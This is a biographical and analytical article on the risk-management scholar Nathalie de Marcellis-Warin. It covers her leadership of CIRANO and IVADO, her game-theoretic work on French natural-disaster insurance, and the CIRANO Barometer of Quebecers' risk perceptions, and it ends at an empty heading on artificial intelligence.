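# Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin: career and research, from disaster insurance to artificial intelligence

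## Education, university post and leadership of CIRANO and IVADO

Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin is a risk-management scholar and full professor at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school. Since 1 September 2026 she has also been chief executive of IVADO, a consortium for research, training and knowledge transfer in artificial intelligence (AI). From August 2016 to August 2026 she led CIRANO, Montréal's interuniversity centre for research on organizations, which studies public policy and risk for government and private partners. She first researched insurance against natural disasters and computer crime. Later she measured which dangers worry Quebecers, and more recently she has studied how organizations adopt AI and how society should govern it.

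Risk management means identifying what could go wrong in an activity, estimating how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and deciding whether to prevent it, insure against it or accept it. Much of her own work concerns two related ideas, risk perception and social acceptability. Risk perception is how serious people judge a danger to be, which may differ from what experts or accident data suggest. Social acceptability is how willing people are to accept a project, policy or technology that affects them, and on what conditions. The transport of hazardous materials, one of her long-standing subjects, involves all three. An engineer can estimate the chance of a spill on a given road, but residents may judge the danger differently, and a route that is safe by the engineer's estimate can still fail because they reject it.

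### From Cachan to Montréal

According to her IVADO profile, de Marcellis-Warin holds a master's in applied mathematics from Aix-Marseille University and a doctorate in management science from the École normale supérieure de Cachan, a selective state school near Paris now called ENS Paris-Saclay. CIRANO says she specialized in risk management and insurance during her doctorate. She taught at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne and at the business school HEC Paris before moving to Quebec.

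CIRANO took her on as a postdoctoral researcher in 2000. She was already publishing under the name Nathalie de Marcellis, and her first article on French disaster insurance dates from 1997. In the summer of 2001 she wrote for a CIRANO newsletter on technological risks. *Les entreprises semblent sous-estimer les risques qui apparaissent avec l’Internet* (2001), her article on companies' exposure to Internet crime, lists her as a Ph.D. with two affiliations, the postdoctoral post in Montréal and an associate position at GRID, a research group at her old school, ENS Cachan.

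The newsletter belonged to a project she ran with Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné, a professor in Polytechnique's Department of Mathematics and Industrial Engineering, which she later joined. The company AGRA Monenco, a university chair and a federal research grant funded the start of the work, and the civil security centre of the Montréal urban community was a partner. Her research since then has typically had similar backers.

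### Polytechnique Montréal

By November 2009 she was working with colleagues at Polytechnique. That month, Lacroix, De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues (2009) presented *La chaire Marianne-Mareschal à l'École Polytechnique de Montréal*, a paper on a chair that encourages women to go into engineering, at a conference in Paris. Earlier in her career she was an associate professor (*professeure agrégée*), according to *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*, her record in EconBiz, a catalogue of economics literature. She had become a full professor by September 2020.

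Her position in the school is slightly unusual. Her chair is in a department of mathematics and engineering, but her subject is management science, and librarians classify her as an economist in her EconBiz record. This mix of fields matches her methods, which CIRANO describes as economic analysis, cost-benefit analysis, survey data analysis and, more recently, work on large sets of unstructured data such as text.

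She is also academic director of PolyFinances, a student finance group at Polytechnique. At CIRANO, she has worked on Bourstad, a stock-market simulation for financial education, in each school year from 2020–2021 to 2024–2025, mostly with Paul Bourget.

### What CIRANO is and who pays for it

CIRANO describes its mission as speeding up the transfer of knowledge between researchers and practitioners. In practice, academics from several universities carry out studies that ministries, public agencies and companies need, and the centre publishes many of the results as reports.

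The front matter of de Marcellis-Warin and Michel-Kerjan's working paper *The Public-Private Sector Risk-Sharing in the French Insurance "Cat. Nat. System"* (November 2001) describes how CIRANO was then organized. It was a private non-profit organization under Quebec's companies law. Its income came from member organizations' fees, an infrastructure grant from Quebec's ministry of research, science and technology, and the grants and paid mandates that its research teams won. Seven of its 25 partner organizations were universities or university-level schools, including Polytechnique. The others included Quebec's finance ministry, the Bank of Canada, the City of Montréal, the public utility Hydro-Québec, several commercial banks, and manufacturers such as Bombardier and Pratt & Whitney Canada.

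That list is 25 years old, and the membership has surely changed, but the tie to government has lasted. When CIRANO renewed her presidency in 2020, it called the finance ministry its main partner. Part of the centre's support therefore comes from bodies whose policies it studies, which matters when reading its commissioned reports. In 2001, CIRANO's working papers carried a standard notice that the opinions in them were the authors' own and not necessarily those of the centre or its partners.

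Some of the projects that CIRANO lists under her name concern the economy of particular industries or regions, such as a 2024 report on why Quebec mining companies do or do not adopt new technologies, and a 2020 study of what makes the Laurentians region attractive. A March 2026 report estimates what it costs society when construction work damages buried pipes and cables. Other projects deal with consumers' confidence in food, the use of cryptoassets in Quebec, and the supply of mathematical talent in the province. Her most frequent co-author in this work is Ingrid Peignier, who in 2020 was CIRANO's senior director of partnerships and research promotion.

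### Vice-president, then president

She rose through CIRANO over the next decade and a half, but the centre has given two dates for when she became vice-president. Its current biography lists her in the post from 2008 to 2016, while its *Appointment of Ms. Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin as President and Chief Executive Officer* (2016) dates her role as fellow and vice-president of its groups on risk and sustainable development from 2009. Both dates could be right, since the second may refer only to her role in those groups.

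CIRANO's board appointed her president and chief executive for five years, and she succeeded Claude Montmarquette on 29 August 2016. On 22 September 2020 the board voted unanimously to renew her appointment early, for a term from 1 June 2021 to 31 May 2026. CIRANO announced the renewal on 2 October in a press release, *Renouvellement du mandat de Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, présidente-directrice générale* (2020). In it, Louise Roy, who chaired the board, praised her for gathering leading researchers around her. Marc Sirois, an associate deputy minister at the finance ministry, said that she had mobilized researchers to contribute to collective thinking about the COVID-19 health crisis.

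CIRANO announced her departure on 16 February 2026 and described it as planned. Her term formally ended in May, but she stayed until August to finish current projects and ease the transition. The notice, CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin will conclude this summer ten years of leadership* (2026), is also the fullest statement of what the centre thinks she achieved:

- She carried out two strategic plans, which CIRANO says improved the quality of its science and the productivity of its researchers.
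- She gave the organization of research more structure, notably by setting up a scientific committee.
- During the pandemic she quickly assembled and coordinated a group of experts from several disciplines, who produced analyses for public decision-makers at short notice.
- She led the creation, with the federal government as partner, of an economic "digital twin" of the region around the St. Lawrence and the Great Lakes.

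This is an employer's tribute to a departing chief executive, and it contains no figures on productivity, budgets or how governments used the advice. Sirois's praise in 2020 came from the centre's main partner. The claims about management and morale therefore come from people with a stake in the centre.

The centre's published work allows a partial check on the other two. On the pandemic, it supports CIRANO's account, at least as to the speed and variety of the work. By 3 September 2020, de Marcellis-Warin and three colleagues had published a report on risk perceptions and economic recovery. She also reviewed the types of contact-tracing app with Christophe Mondin and, in January 2022, published an exploratory estimate with health and economics researchers of how many Quebecers had caught the virus or developed symptoms. It is harder to establish how far any of this work changed government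 decisions.

A digital twin is a computer model of a real system, which researchers feed with data so they can test changes before they happen in the world. CIRANO's version covers trade and shipping along the river and the lakes, and is used in part to estimate how changes in the water would affect maritime traffic and international trade. In preparation, the centre published a report in December 2021 on how the many parties that move goods through the corridor could share their data, with de Marcellis-Warin as the first researcher listed. On the digital-twin study of shipping, CIRANO lists Thierry Warin first and her fifth in a team of nine. "Led the creation" may be a fair description of her part in launching the project, but she worked on it as part of a group.

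On 27 August 2026, more than 120 people, including government representatives and past board members, attended a farewell evening at the centre. CIRANO (2026) reported that Pierre-Carl Michaud would take over as director on 1 September. He had already worked with her on the estimate of COVID-19 cases and on a study of Quebecers' access to primary health care, which CIRANO published in February 2026.

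She continued her research at CIRANO after stepping down as president. She still heads its research group on the socioeconomic impacts of digital technology and is its principal investigator for innovation and digital transformation. In October 2026, a month after she left office, CIRANO published a study of young employees in Quebec's public service that she had worked on with Peignier.

### The move to IVADO

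CIRANO (2026) announced on 1 June that she would head IVADO from 1 September. Both organizations depend on cooperation between universities that otherwise compete, and both exist partly to bring academic research to people who can use it. IVADO has a narrower field, AI, and includes fewer universities.

Université de Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal jointly created IVADO as the Institute for Data Valorization. Gilles Savard ran it from the start until the end of July 2021, having chosen not to seek another term (IVADO, 2021). By the end of 2023, McGill University and Université Laval had joined, and IVADO (2023) described itself as a consortium led by Université de Montréal with the support of the other four institutions.

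Luc Vinet, a mathematical physicist and former rector of Université de Montréal, succeeded Savard. IVADO (2025) extended his term by one year, to 31 May 2026, which left three months between its scheduled end and the start of de Marcellis-Warin's. She had previously been an associate researcher at the consortium. She also trained in mathematics but, unlike Vinet, has spent most of her career studying how people and institutions deal with uncertain dangers. Her recent work on AI is more about its adoption and effects than its algorithms.

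According to IVADO, her duties are to set its strategy, strengthen partnerships with universities, governments and industry, and advance R3AI, its research programme for "robust, reasoning and responsible" AI.

### Harvard, advisory bodies and honours

Alongside her posts in Montréal, she has been a visiting scientist at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health since 2015, according to an older biography, IVADO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*. The school's website has a page for her that lists her professorship at Polytechnique and her former title at CIRANO. An earlier profile, CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*, places her in the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, within the school's environmental health department, and connects her work on unstructured data to a research project with Harvard.

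She sits on Quebec's Commission on Ethics in Science and Technology, which advises the provincial government. She founded the RISQH network on patient safety in 2008 and co-founded the Réseau francophone international en conseil scientifique, a French-speaking network on scientific advice to governments. IVADO also says she has contributed to the Society for Risk Analysis, the international association of her field, and to UNESCO's Information for All Programme, but does not specify her role in either.

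Her main public honour came in 2026, when the City of Montréal made her a Knight of the Ordre de Montréal, which recognizes distinguished residents. She was one of 17 people to receive the insignia that year. The citation, Ordre de Montréal's *Nathalie De Marcellis-Warin* (2026), lists her work on risk perception and communication, the effects of AI and the resilience of health care, as well as her frequent media appearances. The city does not employ her, so its judgement is more independent than CIRANO's, but the city was one of CIRANO's partners in 2001, and such citations are always written to praise.

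The city credits her with more than 100 scientific publications and over 10 books. Her Polytechnique Montréal directory entry, *De Marcellis-Warin, Nathalie*, lists 130 items: 42 journal articles, 31 conference papers, 20 book chapters, 6 books, 30 reports and a dataset. The articles, papers, chapters and books total 99, so the city's first figure holds up only if it includes reports. The city's book count is also higher than Polytechnique's, and may include edited volumes or reports that the school files elsewhere. CIRANO counts more than 40 reports, again more than the school does. On any of these counts, studies for governments and other organizations make up a large share of her writing.

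## Early research on insuring natural disasters and Internet risks

De Marcellis-Warin's earliest publications deal with losses that insurers were reluctant to cover. She mainly studied the Cat. Nat. system (short for *catastrophes naturelles*), through which France has insured natural disasters since 1982. In the same years she also studied computer crime, a risk that insurers had little experience with and offered few contracts to cover.

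### How the Cat. Nat. system works

Before 1982, French insurers refused to cover most natural disasters. Serious floods at the end of 1981 led to a law of 13 July 1982, which added disaster cover to every policy for damage to property or vehicles. The scheme works in five steps:

1. Everyone who holds such a policy pays a surcharge. The finance ministry sets it as a percentage of the ordinary premium, at the same rate throughout France. At 20%, a household with a €300 premium pays another €60, whether it lives beside a river or on a hill.
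2. After a disaster, ministers decide by decree whether to declare a state of natural catastrophe. Without the decree, the scheme pays nothing.
3. Private insurers assess the damage and compensate their customers. In 2001 the law gave them three months.
4. Insurers can pass part of their premiums and losses to the Caisse centrale de réassurance (CCR), a state-owned reinsurer, which is a company that insures insurers. The share they pass on is the cession rate. They may also use another reinsurer or none, but most choose CCR.
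5. If CCR runs out of money, the state pays the rest, without limit.

The scheme covers floods, droughts, earthquakes, landslides and avalanches. It excludes wind, hail and the weight of snow, which private insurers cover without state help. Because of these exclusions, only €305 million, about 4%, of the €7.3 billion of insured damage that the storms Lothar and Martin caused in France in December 1999 fell on the Cat. Nat. system. Even so, CCR had just €150 million in its equalization reserve, the money it sets aside in good years for bad ones, and had to call on the state guarantee for the first time.

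De Marcellis and the economist Erwann Michel-Kerjan, then at the École Polytechnique in Paris, gave these figures in CIRANO's newsletter of summer 2001. They thought the scheme had worked well, since victims received their money fairly quickly, but they doubted that it could withstand a much larger disaster. They estimated that a repeat of the great flood of 1856 would cause €6 billion in direct damage, and that an earthquake at Nice would cause nearly €20 billion in insured damage. They also saw a weakness in the uniform surcharge, which gives people little reason to protect their homes because everyone pays the same rate whether or not they do so.

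The surcharge on homes and business property began at 5.5%, stood at 9% in the 1990s and rose to 12% in 2001. It stayed at 12% for 24 years, according to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. On 1 January 2025 it rose to 20%, and the rate for vehicles rose from 6% to 9%, as the deputy Hervé Saulignac noted in a question to the prime minister.

The increase came after years of deficits. Losses were 119% of premiums between 2016 and 2024, with a deficit in eight of the nine years, according to CCR's annual report for 2025, *Rapport au Ministre de l'Économie, des Finances et de la Souveraineté industrielle*. By the end of 2024 CCR's reserve was almost empty, according to a bill before the Assemblée nationale.

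Batiactu's *Vers un examen du régime des catastrophes naturelles tous les cinq ans* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government committed to reviewing the rate every five years. Parliament then passed a law on 4 December 2026 (date from Boursorama's *Catastrophes naturelles*, 2026) that lets policyholders use their compensation to make a building more resistant, not only to restore it. The law also provides for an increase in the surcharge, according to Batiweb's *Catastrophes naturelles*. The provision on repairs partly addresses the lack of prevention that de Marcellis and Michel-Kerjan identified in 2001.

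### A game between the state and the insurers

Insurers passed most of their disaster business to CCR in the scheme's early years, but later kept more than half of it. In November 2001, de Marcellis-Warin and Michel-Kerjan proposed an explanation using a signalling game, a model in which a better-informed player moves first and the other player draws conclusions from that move.

The state is better informed about these risks than insurers are. Municipalities have records of past disasters, and the 1982 law required plans that map local risks. Insurers had refused to cover these risks before 1982. Afterwards they could not charge more in dangerous places, so they had little reason to pay for expensive studies to identify them. They did not set up a joint body to bring the official plans into their own database until 2000.

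In the model, the probability of a disaster is either low or high. The state knows which and sets the surcharge. Insurers see only the surcharge, revise their beliefs about the risk, and choose the cession rate, α. The model treats them as a single player with this utility:

V = (1 − α)(βΠ − pD) − (k/2)(1 − α)²p(1 − p)D² + m

Π is the total of ordinary premiums and β is the surcharge rate, so βΠ is the surcharge collected. D is the damage a disaster would cause, and p is the probability of the disaster. The first term is the expected profit on the share that insurers keep. The second is a penalty for uncertainty, which grows with the square of that share and with k, the insurers' aversion to risk. The last term, m, is a commission the state pays insurers for taking part.

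In a made-up example of the formula, D is 100, k is 0.05, and p is either 0.1 or 0.3, which insurers consider equally likely. A low surcharge brings in 10, which equals the expected loss if the risk is low. If the risk is high, the expected loss is 30. Insurers who cannot tell whether the risk is low or high therefore expect to pay out 20 for every 10 they collect. Any share of the risk they keep loses money on average, even before the penalty for uncertainty, so they cede as much as CCR will take.

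Now let the surcharge bring in 100, and let insurers know that p is 0.3. Keeping all the business would earn them 70 on average, but with a large risk attached. The share that maximizes V is:

1 − α = (βΠ − pD) / (k·p(1 − p)D²) = 70 / 105 ≈ 0.67

The insurers would like to keep about two thirds of the risk. CCR originally accepted cession rates between 40% and 90%, so in practice they would keep only 60%.

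In calculating its utility, the state counts the surcharge as a cost to the public, adds any profit that CCR makes, and subtracts λ times any shortfall that the state has to cover. A high λ means that the state is very reluctant to pay after a disaster, for instance because the same money would achieve more if spent on prevention. The table below shows the state's utility with the numbers above and CCR's original limits. It leaves out the commission, which is the same in every case, and assumes that insurers take a high surcharge as a sign of high risk.

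| | Surcharge of 10, insurers cede 90% | Surcharge of 100, insurers cede 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (p = 0.1) | −1.9 − 8.1λ | −64 |
| High risk (p = 0.3) | −3.7 − 24.3λ | −72 |

If λ is below about 2.8, the state does better with the low surcharge whatever it knows about the risk. Insurers then learn nothing from the surcharge and cede 90%. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium because the informed player behaves the same way in both situations. Insurers collect premiums, handle claims and earn their commission, but carry little of the risk.

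If λ is between about 2.8 and 7.7, the state charges 10 when the risk is low and 100 when it is high. Insurers can now infer the risk from the surcharge, so this is a separating equilibrium. They still cede 90% of the low risk, since it offers them no profit, but keep 60% of the high risk because the state overpays them to do so. This is the paper's most surprising result, because insurers normally prefer good risks. Above 7.7, the state would want the high surcharge even when the risk is low, and neither equilibrium holds.

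### Does the high surcharge cover the damage?

De Marcellis-Warin and Michel-Kerjan compared both equilibria with the scheme's history. When the surcharge was 5.5%, insurers ceded 85% of the business in 1982–83 and 75% in 1986, which resembles the pooling case. In the 1990s, when France suffered repeated floods and droughts and the surcharge was 9%, insurers ceded an average of 43%, close to the minimum of 40%. The two researchers took this as support for the separating case.

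The match is weaker than it looks. They reported in their newsletter article of the same year that the cession rate had already fallen to 43% by 1988, before those floods and droughts. They attributed the fall to insurers' growing knowledge of the risks and to lower losses, whereas in the model insurers keep more because they expect losses to be high. CCR also cut the maximum rate to 60% in 1997 and offered only a single rate of 50% from January 2000, so by the time the paper appeared, insurers that used CCR no longer had the choice that the model describes.

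A bigger difficulty is the assumption that a high surcharge brings in at least enough to pay for the entire damage, not just the expected loss. In the example, this makes the surcharge ten times as high in a high-risk period as in a low-risk one. The surcharge actually rose from 5.5% to 9%, an increase of 64%. If total premiums stay the same, that increase leaves insurers a profit only when the high risk is less than 1.64 times the low one. In the example, the high risk is three times the low one. A 64% increase would raise the surcharge from 10 to about 16, well below the expected loss of 30, so insurers would cede all they could even though they knew the risk was high.

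According to a note in the paper, a reserve would lower the required surcharge. If CCR had 20 in reserve and took 40% of the business, a surcharge of 50 would be enough to keep the state from having to pay. But at 50, insurers would want to keep only about a fifth of the business, and CCR's reserve would be too small to cover the rest. Given the insurers' reaction, the surcharge must still reach almost 70.

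Events also cast doubt on the assumption. CCR called on the state guarantee after the 1999 storms, when the surcharge was 9%, a rate classed as high in the paper. CCR figures show that even at 12%, premiums failed to cover losses in most years from 2016 to 2024. The surcharge has tended to follow losses rather than give advance warning of high risk. A more modest conclusion holds without the assumption. Insurers will keep disaster risk if the price leaves them enough profit, and at a low price they act mainly as a payment service for the state.

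*Risk Selection in Natural Disaster Insurance the Case of France* models the same scheme but raises a different concern, that private companies can pass their high-risk customers to the state reinsurer. Because the surcharge rate is the same in safe and dangerous regions, customers in dangerous ones are the least profitable to keep. This does not strictly contradict the model by de Marcellis-Warin and Michel-Kerjan, which compares quiet and dangerous periods for the whole country and has a single insurer with no regions to choose between. Their result therefore cannot show that insurers would willingly keep the worst risks themselves.

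### From natural disasters to terrorism

The paper came out two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in a note the pair suggest that the question of public and private roles applies to all large-scale risks. They took this up in a new version, *Catastrophe risk sharing and public-private partnerships* (2003). After the attacks, insurers could no longer find affordable reinsurance, and some stopped covering extreme events. In the 2001 model, the pair had assumed a commission high enough to keep insurers in the scheme. In the 2003 version, insurers can choose to leave, and the state can use the surcharge to persuade them to stay.

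The journal article, *Public-Private Programs for Covering Extreme Events* (Michel-Kerjan and de Marcellis-Warin, 2006), followed three years later. It kept the two main outcomes, in which insurers either act as intermediaries or hold most of the risk. It added an analysis of what happens when the state shares its information with insurers, and applied it to both natural hazards and terrorism.

Terrorism fits the model better than floods do in one respect. A government may have intelligence about planned attacks that insurers cannot obtain, and publishing it can endanger national security. By contrast, flood maps are easy to publish, and insurers learn about floods from the claims they pay.

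Sharing information about natural hazards has its own drawback, which the two had noticed in 2001. They asked how long people in safe areas would accept paying the same rate as people on a flood plain, unless the law forced them to, if everyone knew exactly how dangerous each place was. The uniform surcharge may depend partly on people not knowing who gains from it.

### Companies and Internet risks

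Her work on computer crime began with the same two obstacles to insurance, that the risks are uncertain and that customers underestimate them. In her 2001 newsletter article, de Marcellis divided computer risks into accidents, errors and malicious acts, and argued that malicious acts were the hardest to deal with. An attacker could plant a program that opened a company's network to outside control, flood its e-mail, alter its website or impersonate a business partner. The company might then lose data, sales or its reputation, and could be liable if someone relied on information that an attacker had changed.

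She cited a 2001 survey by the consulting firm KPMG as evidence that companies were unprepared. It found that 29% of companies with an Internet connection had no suitable security system. Among the risk managers surveyed, 40% admitted that their knowledge of the subject was poor. Very few companies had changed how they controlled access to their systems after going online.

These figures are better evidence that companies were poorly prepared than that they underestimated the risks. A manager who knows little about a danger may overestimate it as easily as underestimate it, and a company may leave its network exposed because protection is expensive. KPMG also sold advice on managing risk, so it had an interest in alarming results. De Marcellis was suitably careful in her title, writing only that companies "seem" to underestimate the risks.

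She plausibly explained why companies might misjudge Internet risks. Victims tended to keep quiet about attacks, to protect their image or avoid worrying shareholders, so other companies heard little about them. Many companies also misjudged where the threat came from. In 80% of cases, she wrote, the culprit or an accomplice had a past or present contract with the victim, as an employee or a supplier might. A company that guarded only against outside hackers would miss most of the danger. The article gives no source for the 80% figure.

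In an earlier study, published in 1999, de Marcellis-Warin and A. Gratacap found that insurers were following the new technologies closely but hesitated to offer comprehensive cover. The law was still unsettled on basic questions, such as how to prove that an online sale had taken place and which country's law applied to a dispute. Few companies were asking for cover, so insurers also had little reason to develop it. By 2001, insurers including Lloyd's, AIG, Chubb, Zurich and AXA were selling policies against business interruption caused by "cyber-vandalism". Private insurers entered this market on their own, whereas flood insurance in France had required a law and a state guarantee.

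She also used an experiment to study how insurers make decisions about traditional computer risks and the new risks that came with the Internet, the subject of a seminar she gave at CIRANO on 9 February 2001. According to the newsletter, a working paper was to follow soon, but it does not appear in her publication list on RePEc, a database of economics research. That list also omits her study with Gratacap. The experiment's design and results are therefore unknown.

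## Measuring how Quebecers perceive risks

In her work on insurance, de Marcellis-Warin compared what the state and insurers knew about a danger. Since 2011 she has also studied how the public perceives risks, mainly through the CIRANO Barometer, a survey of about 1,000 Quebecers that she now runs with Ingrid Peignier. CIRANO describes it as an annual survey of 47 issues, but there have been eight surveys in 15 years, and the list of issues changes. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier's *Perception des risques au Québec* reports 54 issues in 2021, and the 2025 survey had 57. CIRANO lists a project for a 2027 edition.

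### How the Barometer works

The polling firm Léger selects respondents at random from its online panel, within quotas for region, age and sex, until each quota is full. *Baromètre CIRANO 2025* (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2025) reports that Léger contacted 1,624 people for the latest edition, and 1,004 answered between 25 and 28 August 2025. Weighting then brings the sample closer to the 2021 census on age, sex, region, mother tongue, education and children at home. For example, if a group makes up 5% of the sample but 10% of the population, each of its members counts double.

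Weighting cannot correct every gap. Only panel members can take part, so the respondents are not a random sample of Quebecers. People aged 75 and over made up 6.3% of respondents, about half their share of the adult population, so any finding about them is based on roughly 63 people.

Respondents answer five main sets of questions:

- **Concerns:** which one or two of ten broad categories, such as natural risks or the health system, worry them most, first for themselves and then for Quebec.
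- **Perceived risk:** how great a risk each of the 57 issues poses to Quebec, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (very great).
- **Trust:** how far they trust the government to manage each issue, also from 1 to 5. "Government" covers both Ottawa and Quebec City, so a low score could reflect on either.
- **Benefits:** how much Quebec gains from 22 of the issues. The other 35 include floods and terrorism, which have no benefits to rate.
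- **Acceptance:** whether they favour or oppose the same 22, on a four-point scale with no neutral option.

De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier rank the issues by mean score, leaving out anyone who answered "don't know". They also rank them by the share of all respondents who call the risk great or very great. Nanotechnology is seventh from the bottom by mean score but third from the bottom by share, at 16%. That share is low partly because 32% of respondents answered "don't know". Among those who gave a rating, it was about 24%.

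### Results since 2011

The cost of living, housing and health care ranked highest in the latest edition, which CIRANO (2025) released on 19 December. Overcrowded emergency rooms had the highest mean score, 4.32 out of 5, and 81% of respondents called them a great or very great risk. Food prices and the cost of living followed at 78% each, then affordable housing at 76%. Earthquakes came last, at 11%.

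The health system was Quebecers' leading personal concern from the first edition, in 2011, until economic worries overtook it in 2022 (CIRANO, 2022). In 2025, 48% named economic and financial risks among their main personal concerns, and 43% named the health system. For Quebec as a whole, the health system still came first, named by 37%, while 28% named economic and financial risks.

Some early issues are no longer in the survey. CIRANO's *Perception des risques au Québec*, on the 2012 survey, mentions the plan to refurbish Gentilly-2, Quebec's only nuclear power plant. The plant closed that December, and the researchers later dropped nuclear power from the list.

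The table shows the percentage of respondents who called each risk great or very great in the last four editions.

| Issue | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcrowded emergency rooms | 79 | 77 | 83 | 81 |
| Cost of living and interest rates | 59 | 65 | 85 | 78 |
| Renegotiation of trade agreements with the United States | 43 | 27 | 28 | 60 |
| Immigration | 48 | 31 | 37 | 55 |
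| Price of energy, such as petrol | 59 | 59 | 82 | 55 |
| Transport of hazardous materials | 38 | 37 | 33 | 31 |
| Epidemics | 27 | 54 | 50 | 30 |

Many of these changes follow events. Concern about epidemics doubled during the pandemic and then fell almost to its old level. Petrol fell from about $2.00 a litre in the summer of 2022 to about $1.60 in 2025, and concern about energy prices fell by 27 points. News coverage probably matters too. The share of respondents who named the management of public projects as a main concern for Quebec rose from 9% in 2022 to 16% in the 2025 survey, which took place while a public inquiry was questioning ministers about SAAQclic, the troubled online service of Quebec's automobile insurance board.

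Opposition to immigration has risen by three quarters since 2022, from 24% to 42%, though de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier write that it has doubled. It was already 38% in 2018. The share who thought immigration beneficial was 32% in 2018, 53% in 2022 and 32% again in 2025. Opinion hardened sharply after 2022, but on these two measures it mostly returned to where it had been before the pandemic. The researchers warn that comparing with 2022 alone can mislead.

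Trust in government is low, with a mean of 2.59 out of 5 across the 57 issues. It is highest for vaccination and lowest for affordable housing, where 70% of respondents have little or no confidence. On every issue, people who see more risk tend to trust the government less. The survey cannot show whether one causes the other, and a bad experience in an emergency room could easily both raise perceived risk and lower trust.

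### The case for using perceptions in policy

De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier argue that public decisions should take account of perceived risk as well as expert estimates. They give two reasons. People act on what they believe, so a mistaken belief can have serious consequences. Acceptance of a project also depends on how people see its risks and benefits and on whether they trust the institutions in charge.

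In *Perceptions des risques et relance de l'économie en situation de pandémie*, Kröger, Bellemare and de Marcellis-Warin started from the premise that the economy could recover from the pandemic only if people returned to productive work. Employees who believed their workplace was unsafe might stay away even if health officials thought it safe to reopen.

The 2025 Barometer shows how public concern can diverge from an official measure. Inflation in Quebec had fallen to 2.7% in the year to August 2025, but the share of respondents who saw the cost of living as a great or very great risk was only seven points lower than in 2022. An official who looked only at inflation might have concluded that the public was worrying too much.

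But prices still rise when inflation falls, only more slowly. In the survey, 91% of respondents correctly said that prices had gone up over the previous 12 months. Food had risen by 3.3% and housing by 5.1%. The public's concern was therefore a useful sign of the pressure on households that spent most of their income on rent and groceries, which the overall inflation rate understated.

This supports only part of the argument, because an inflation rate is not an expert estimate of risk. The case is harder when experts have good evidence that a fear is unfounded, since a government that spends money on that fear may have less for a greater danger. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier ask how to get accurate information to people, and do not treat public opinion as a substitute for evidence. They find that people trust independent experts most, with 62% expressing confidence in them.

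Their case for better economic education is weaker. They used a statistical model to find who was most likely to name economic risks as a personal concern, and concluded that uncertainty was one of the strongest causes. Compared with distrusting the government, having no opinion on its handling of food prices multiplied the odds by about 22, but having no opinion on its handling of the cost of living divided them by about 21. Someone who gave both answers would be about as likely to worry as someone who distrusted the government on both. Only 3–4% of respondents gave either answer, so these large effects could come from a few dozen people.

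### Hazardous materials and patient safety

In 2025, 59% of Quebecers opposed the transport of hazardous materials, down from 69% in 2018, though only 31% saw it as a great or very great risk. Only 10% thought it clearly beneficial, and 17% trusted the government to manage it.

It is hard to know what respondents meant by opposing this transport, since fuel and industrial chemicals have to reach their users somehow. They might have wanted different routes, stricter rules or less use of the products, but the survey had no question asking them to choose among these options.

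De Marcellis-Warin has also studied the subject from the companies' side, in a project with Elizabeth Boyer on hazardous-materials transport and supply-chain risk. Combining the two makes sense because a shipment may pass through several companies, and a mistake by one can endanger the next. CIRANO lists no published report from the project, so its practical results are unclear.

She helped build RISQH, a network founded in 2008 where people in health care institutions share their experience of managing risk, protecting patients and improving care. CIRANO's current profile calls her the network's founder, while an older CIRANO profile calls her co-founder and president. The network can help hospitals avoid repeating one another's mistakes. It addresses a problem she had described in 2001, when she wrote that companies learned little from Internet attacks because the victims kept quiet.

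Neither profile gives membership figures or evidence that care became safer, and the Barometer cannot supply this information either. The share of Quebecers who saw hospital infections as a great or very great risk fell from 54% in 2022 to 43% in 2025, but fading memories of the pandemic could explain the drop as easily as cleaner hospitals. Distinguishing between these explanations would require infection records.

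### What the ratings can and cannot support

The same limit applies to the whole survey, which records what people say, not what they do or how much danger they face. Respondents can also interpret the word "risk" differently. One may rate earthquakes low because they are rare, while another rates them high because a single one could do great damage.

Stated preferences can also conflict. To balance Quebec's budget, 69% of respondents supported cutting government spending, but only 21% supported reducing public services. Some may have believed that the government could save the money by becoming more efficient. Even so, a minister who relied on the 69% figure would misjudge how people might react to actual cuts.

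Wording made a large difference to the answers about mining. When asked whether they favoured or opposed mining, 56% of respondents were in favour. When asked whether Quebec should rely more on its mineral resources "to support its economy", 72% said yes, although this would presumably mean more mining. The second question mentioned a benefit and no drawback, which probably explains much of the gap.

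Companies and governments can use research on acceptance to promote a project as well as to decide whether to build it. The Quebec scholar Pierre Batellier has examined how "social acceptability" can be used to win consent for projects that have already been decided on. Consultation may then change how promoters explain a project or which groups they try to win over, but not whether it goes ahead.

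Companies could use the Barometer to decide how to present their projects. CIRANO said the 2012 edition answered the questions of "all major project managers". The Barometer's partners, which in 2025 included Hydro-Québec and the gas distributor Énergir, comment on the questionnaire and help identify new issues. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier find that support for more mining depends mainly on perceived economic benefits and less on trust in the government. A mining company could conclude from this that it should talk about jobs and say little about oversight.

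Their broader stated purpose is to have decision-makers take public concerns into account both when they design policies and when they carry them out. They have presented their results to officials, including at a Quebec civil-security conference, where *Évolution et facteurs explicatifs de la perception des risques* (de Marcellis-Warin, Peignier and Gleize, 2022) drew on ten years of data. They have also reported findings that would be awkward for a promoter. *Baromètre CIRANO 2017* (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2017) reports that Quebecers surveyed in 2016 wanted a greater say in government policy and in decisions on risky projects. These points answer part of the criticism, but a four-point scale still cannot record the conditions on which someone would accept a project.

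A province-wide average also cannot show who would bear the burdens of a project. The Académie des technologies (2026), a French academy, attributes opposition to projects partly to concerns about justice and how burdens and benefits are distributed. The Barometer asks about risks and benefits for Quebec as a whole. Its 2025 sample included only about 25 people from Abitibi-Témiscamingue, Côte-Nord and Nord-du-Québec, three regions where mining is a major industry. The 72% support for more mining is therefore a poor guide to whether people living beside a new mine would accept it.

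## Research and public positions on artificial intelligence

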